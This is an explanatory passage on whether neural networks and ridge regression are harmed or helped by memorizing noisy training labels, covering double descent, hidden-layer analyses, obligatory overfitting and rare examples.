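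The recalculation provably converges when the noise is low enough and the true weights and noise variance are known. With estimated values, the method came close to the lowest possible error over a wide range of sample sizes and noise levels, though only on synthetic data. Its advantage over an estimate based on the signal-to-noise ratio alone was clearest when the noise was strong and there were many inputs per sample.

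## Is memorizing noisy examples harmful, harmless or necessary?

Memorizing noisy examples can be harmful, harmless or necessary, depending mainly on how much noise there is and how large the model is. Memorization alone doesn't determine test error. A network at the interpolation threshold and a much wider one can both reproduce every wrong label in their training data, but the wider one may do fairly well on new examples while the other does badly.

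In linear regression, the harm from memorizing noise depends on how large the weights must be to fit it. Neural networks have no comparable formula. A popular explanation is that a large network confines the effect of each wrong label to a small region around the mislabelled example, like the narrow spikes of a high-degree polynomial that passes through noisy points. Few new examples would fall inside these regions, so most predictions would be unaffected.

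### Are the effects of a wrong label confined?

Gu and colleagues looked for this kind of isolation in the last hidden layer of their networks. For each mislabelled training image, they found the correctly labelled images with the most similar activations and noted which class most of them belonged to. If a picture of a cat labelled as a truck has activations similar to those of correctly labelled cats, a new picture of a cat is likely to as well.

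In two-layer networks trained on MNIST, the neighbours matched the true class for about 70 percent of the mislabelled digits before the threshold and for nearly all of them well beyond it. Test accuracy rose to about 85 percent over the same range. In five-layer networks on CIFAR-10, the share reached about 60 percent, dipped near the threshold and then returned to about the same level.

In ResNet18s, by contrast, the share was zero from the threshold onwards, so the nearest neighbours of a cat labelled as a truck were trucks. Their test error still fell after the peak, so a second descent doesn't require isolation in the last hidden layer. Gu and colleagues accept that this contradicts their hypothesis. They point out that the widest five-layer networks were about 5 percentage points more accurate than the widest ResNet18s when labels were noisy, but the two designs differ in many other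 ways. All these results are correlations, because nobody changed the degree of isolation to see whether test error changed too.

In *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation*, Gamba, Englesson and colleagues (2022) trained five-layer networks on CIFAR-10 with 20 percent label noise. They then made slightly altered copies of every training image and checked whether the network still predicted the training label. They also measured how steeply the loss changed as the image changed.

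The loss was steepest near the interpolation threshold, especially around mislabelled images. It was almost flat in the widest networks, which confidently predicted the wrong label for both a mislabelled image and its altered copies. So these networks do not fit wrong labels with narrow spikes. The effect could still be local, because the altered copies were very close to the originals and two different photographs of cats are much further apart.

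Gamba and colleagues think wide networks do better because they form a stable region around every training image. This helps near correctly labeled images and hurts near mislabeled ones, so average test error falls when most labels are correct. To test the idea, they changed 80 percent of the training labels in 20 of CIFAR-100's classes and left the other 80 classes alone. Test error showed double descent on the untouched classes but not on the corrupted ones, even though the networks became just as smooth around the corrupted classes' images. When they replaced every CIFAR-10 label with a random one, wider networks again became smoother, but their accuracy stayed near chance.

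This is stronger evidence than a correlation across widths, because the experimenters chose which classes to corrupt. It shows that extra width does not protect a class whose labels are mostly wrong. Gamba and colleagues did not test confinement directly, which would require checking whether wide networks' mistakes cluster around mislabelled training images.

### What survives in the hidden layers

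Several later studies suggest that a network can learn much of the true pattern and still give poor answers. *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations* (Umar, Nando Tezoh and colleagues, 2025) compared how different layers arrange the same test images. The researchers took each image's nearest neighbour in one layer and ranked how near it was in another. Their score is zero if neighbours in the first layer perfectly predict those in the second, and about one if the layers are unrelated.

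In very wide networks, the score between hidden layers fell close to zero with both clean and moderately noisy labels. The score between the last hidden layer and the output was also low with clean labels but stayed well above zero with noisy ones. Most of the damage therefore seems to arise in this final step. The ResNet18 result does not contradict this, because Gu and colleagues examined mislabelled training images, while Umar and colleagues examined test images.

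These hidden layers may be robust simply because wide layers keep most of the information in an image whatever the labels are, without separating true labels from noise. In the MNIST experiments, the hidden layers of wide networks trained on clean labels also became nearly equivalent to untrained random features. The study covers only small networks, and it shows only a correlation between low scores and good performance.

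If the final step causes much of the damage, replacing it should help. Ketha and Ramaswamy (2026), in *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization*, tested this on networks that had memorized corrupted labels. They built new classifiers from the networks' hidden activations, using the same corrupted training labels. For most of the networks, a classifier built on at least one of the layers was more accurate on new images than the network itself. They then turned one such classifier, built on the last hidden layer, into new output weights, which in many cases improved the network's test accuracy without further training.

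This was an intervention, so it shows that the networks held useful information that their output layers were not using. But training had not always produced that information. In a ResNet18 with heavy label noise, classifiers built on some early layers before any training were more accurate than the network ever became.

Label noise can also change the hidden layers before a network memorizes it. Sun, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *A Topological Signature of Learning under Noisy Labels*, compared correctly labelled and mislabelled images inside ResNet18s trained on CIFAR-10. After 50 epochs, a measure of loops in the arrangement of activations was 29 to 37 percent higher for the mislabelled images. Yet the networks predicted the incorrect training label for only 7 to 11 percent of those images, and the original label for 71 to 79 percent. An unusual arrangement therefore doesn't prove memorization,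 and this experiment can't show how networks store labels they have fully memorized.

Arithmetic makes the question easier to study because the true rule is known. In *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) trained two-layer networks to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. The training data contained half of the 12,769 possible pairs, and up to 80 percent of their answers were wrong. Test error showed double descent as the networks grew.

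For a closely related network trained on correct answers, mathematicians have worked out a solution in which each hidden neuron's weights follow a cosine wave of a single frequency. Liu and Lu therefore deleted all but the strongest frequency in each neuron of their trained networks. Even when 80 percent of the training answers were wrong, the filtered networks solved nearly all the test problems. The deleted parts, run as a separate network, mostly reproduced the wrong answers.

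A simpler filter also worked on a Transformer that had fitted all its training labels. It reduced the share of wrong labels the model reproduced from 100 to 36.8 percent and raised test accuracy from 76.8 to 87.8 percent. In the two-layer networks, removing whole neurons helped much less than filtering frequencies, so the rule and the memorized errors must share many neurons.

The filter works only because the experimenters know what form the solution takes. It also improved networks trained without any wrong answers, so part of the gain comes from that knowledge. No one has an equivalent description for tasks like recognizing cats. *Reason to Rote* (2025), which studies four-digit addition and questions that require combining two facts, deliberately keeps the noise low. It reports that memorizing a small fraction of wrong answers does little harm to a model's general ability on these tasks,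 but that generalization eventually collapses as the noise increases.

### Does the best penalty prevent memorization?

In linear regression, stopping the model from memorizing noise is only part of how the best ridge penalty removes the peak. Cheng, Duchi and Kuditipudi (2022) proved in *Memorize to Generalize* that when there are more inputs than samples and little noise, the best predictor has to fit the training labels much more closely than the true weights do.

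The reason is visible in the ridge formula. Along direction i, ridge regression leaves a fraction λ/(γᵢ² + λ) of the labels unfitted. When |b| = 1, the best penalty is λ = d s², and squaring what is left over gives

training error = average of s⁴ / (γᵢ²/d + s²)

where the average runs over the n directions that the samples reach. With clearly more inputs than samples, γᵢ²/d is not close to zero in any of them. If s² is small, the penalty therefore leaves a fraction of roughly s² of each label component unfitted, and the squared error is of order s⁴. The true weights would have a training error of s², which is far larger.

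Cheng and colleagues showed that this value is a threshold when n and d grow in a fixed proportion with d larger than n. When the noise is low, the threshold is approximately s⁴/(s² + 1 − n/d). Any predictor with a training error above the threshold has a higher test error than the best predictor, and well above the threshold the extra test error grows at least in proportion to the training error. The proof covers all methods whose weights are a linear function of the labels, including ridge regression, and, if the true weights and the noise are Gaussian, practically every other method. A similar result holds for correlated inputs as long as no direction has far less variance than the others.

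The penalty that reaches this optimum also removes the peak. In the running example with 250 samples, the training error with this penalty is about 0.07 (the low-noise approximation gives 0.083), while the true weights would have an average training error of 0.25. The model still fits some of the noise, but less closely than it would without the penalty.

How much this matters depends on the noise. The next table compares the best penalty with two alternatives, an exact fit and a stronger penalty that raises the training error to the noise floor:

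| Noise variance | Training error with the best penalty | Excess risk, exact fit | Excess risk, best penalty | Excess risk, training error at the noise floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.070 | 0.751 | 0.640 | 0.684 |
| 0.01 | 0.0002 | 0.510 | 0.510 | 0.521 |

With a noise variance of 0.25, fitting too closely is the worse mistake. With 0.01, an exact fit is almost as good as the best penalty and better than stopping at the noise floor. In both rows, 0.5 of the excess risk comes from signal that cannot be learned from 250 samples, so the choice of penalty affects only the remainder. Cheng and colleagues showed that the gap between an exact fit and the best one shrinks in proportion to s⁴ as the noise falls.

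Memorizing noisy examples is "necessary" only because the model cannot separate the signal from the noise mixed into each label component. Noise in the weights only adds error, so a model that could fit the signal alone would do better. But fitting less of the noise also means fitting less of the signal, and when there is little noise, the lost signal adds more error than avoiding the noise removes.

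### Tasks that need an almost exact fit

Simon and colleagues found a similar requirement in kernel ridge regression, which is what a random-feature model becomes when it has infinitely many features. Such a model learns some patterns more readily than others. They assumed that the strength with which the model favours the i-th pattern falls as i^(−α), and that the pattern's squared weight in the true function falls as i^(−β). With many samples and the best penalty, the ratio of training error to test error then approaches zero if and only if

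relative noise ≤ (β − α) / (α(α − 1))

Relative noise is the noise variance divided by the test error an exact fit would have if there were no noise. The condition holds when the labels are clean enough and the true function consists mostly of patterns the model learns easily. With α = 1.5 and β = 2, for example, the relative noise can be as high as two thirds.

They call overfitting "obligatory" in such cases because any larger training error makes predictions worse. With the same exponents, when the training error is a quarter of the test error, the test error is at least about 3 percent above its minimum.

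Simon and colleagues tested the theory on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs, using kernels that correspond to infinitely wide convolutional networks. On all three data sets, test error was lowest when training error was near zero. After they added label noise, test error was lowest when some training error remained, as the formula predicts. The theory closely matched the experiments, but kernels do not learn new features as ordinary networks can, so the result may not fully carry over to those networks.

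The best amount of regularization also depends on the amount of data. More samples reduce the error from signal the model has not yet learned, but the noise variance of each label stays the same. The noise therefore grows relative to that error, and a task where an almost exact fit worked best with fewer samples can need a stronger penalty with more.

### Harmless and lasting damage

The theorem by Bartlett and colleagues concerns benign overfitting, in which a model that fits noisy labels exactly comes close to the best possible accuracy as the data grow. A penalty is then unnecessary but not necessarily harmful. When memorizing is obligatory, a penalty that leaves substantial training error makes the model worse, and more data does not close the gap.

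An exact fit can also do lasting harm, even past the peak. In the running example with 250 samples, an exact fit is clearly worse than the best penalty, and the gap stays about the same if inputs and samples grow in proportion. Simon and colleagues cite experiments by Nakkiran and Bansal and by Mallinar and colleagues in which fitting the training data exactly made real deep networks worse on sufficiently noisy tasks. Xue and colleagues also found that test loss rose in their widest networks, so we shouldn't assume that making a network larger will remove the harm from label noise.

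Popular benchmarks may make memorization look safer than it is. Cheng and colleagues point out that the makers of some data sets, including the image collection ImageNet, often left out examples that annotators disagreed on. Ketha and Ramaswamy cite estimates that 8 to 38.5 percent of the labels in real-world data sets are wrong.

### Wrong labels and rare examples

A model may also need to memorize a correct label. Suppose a collection of animal photographs contains one picture of an unusual breed that looks nothing like its relatives. No pattern in the other pictures gives the right label, so the model has to learn it from that one example. Memorizing this label, unlike memorizing a wrong one, will help the model if the breed turns up again.

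Cheng and colleagues summarize a 2020 proof by Feldman that a classifier sometimes has to memorize some examples to be as accurate as possible. This holds when the data come from many groups, some of them very rare, and the label of one group gives little or no information about the others. In Feldman's sense, a model memorizes an example if its predictions depend strongly on whether that example was in the training data.

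Feldman defines memorization by the influence of a single example, whereas Cheng and colleagues measure how closely a model fits all its labels. Memorizing a rare example helps because the model learns something true about a small group. In noisy linear regression, the benefit comes from fitting the signal in each label, which also means fitting the noise.

A training algorithm often can't tell rare examples from mislabeled ones, since a single photograph with a surprising label could show a rare breed or be labeled wrong. A penalty strong enough to make the model ignore every such label would stop it from learning some mistakes, but also from learning the rare cases. Checking the surprising labels by hand, or collecting more pictures of the same kind, would provide the information needed to tell them apart.
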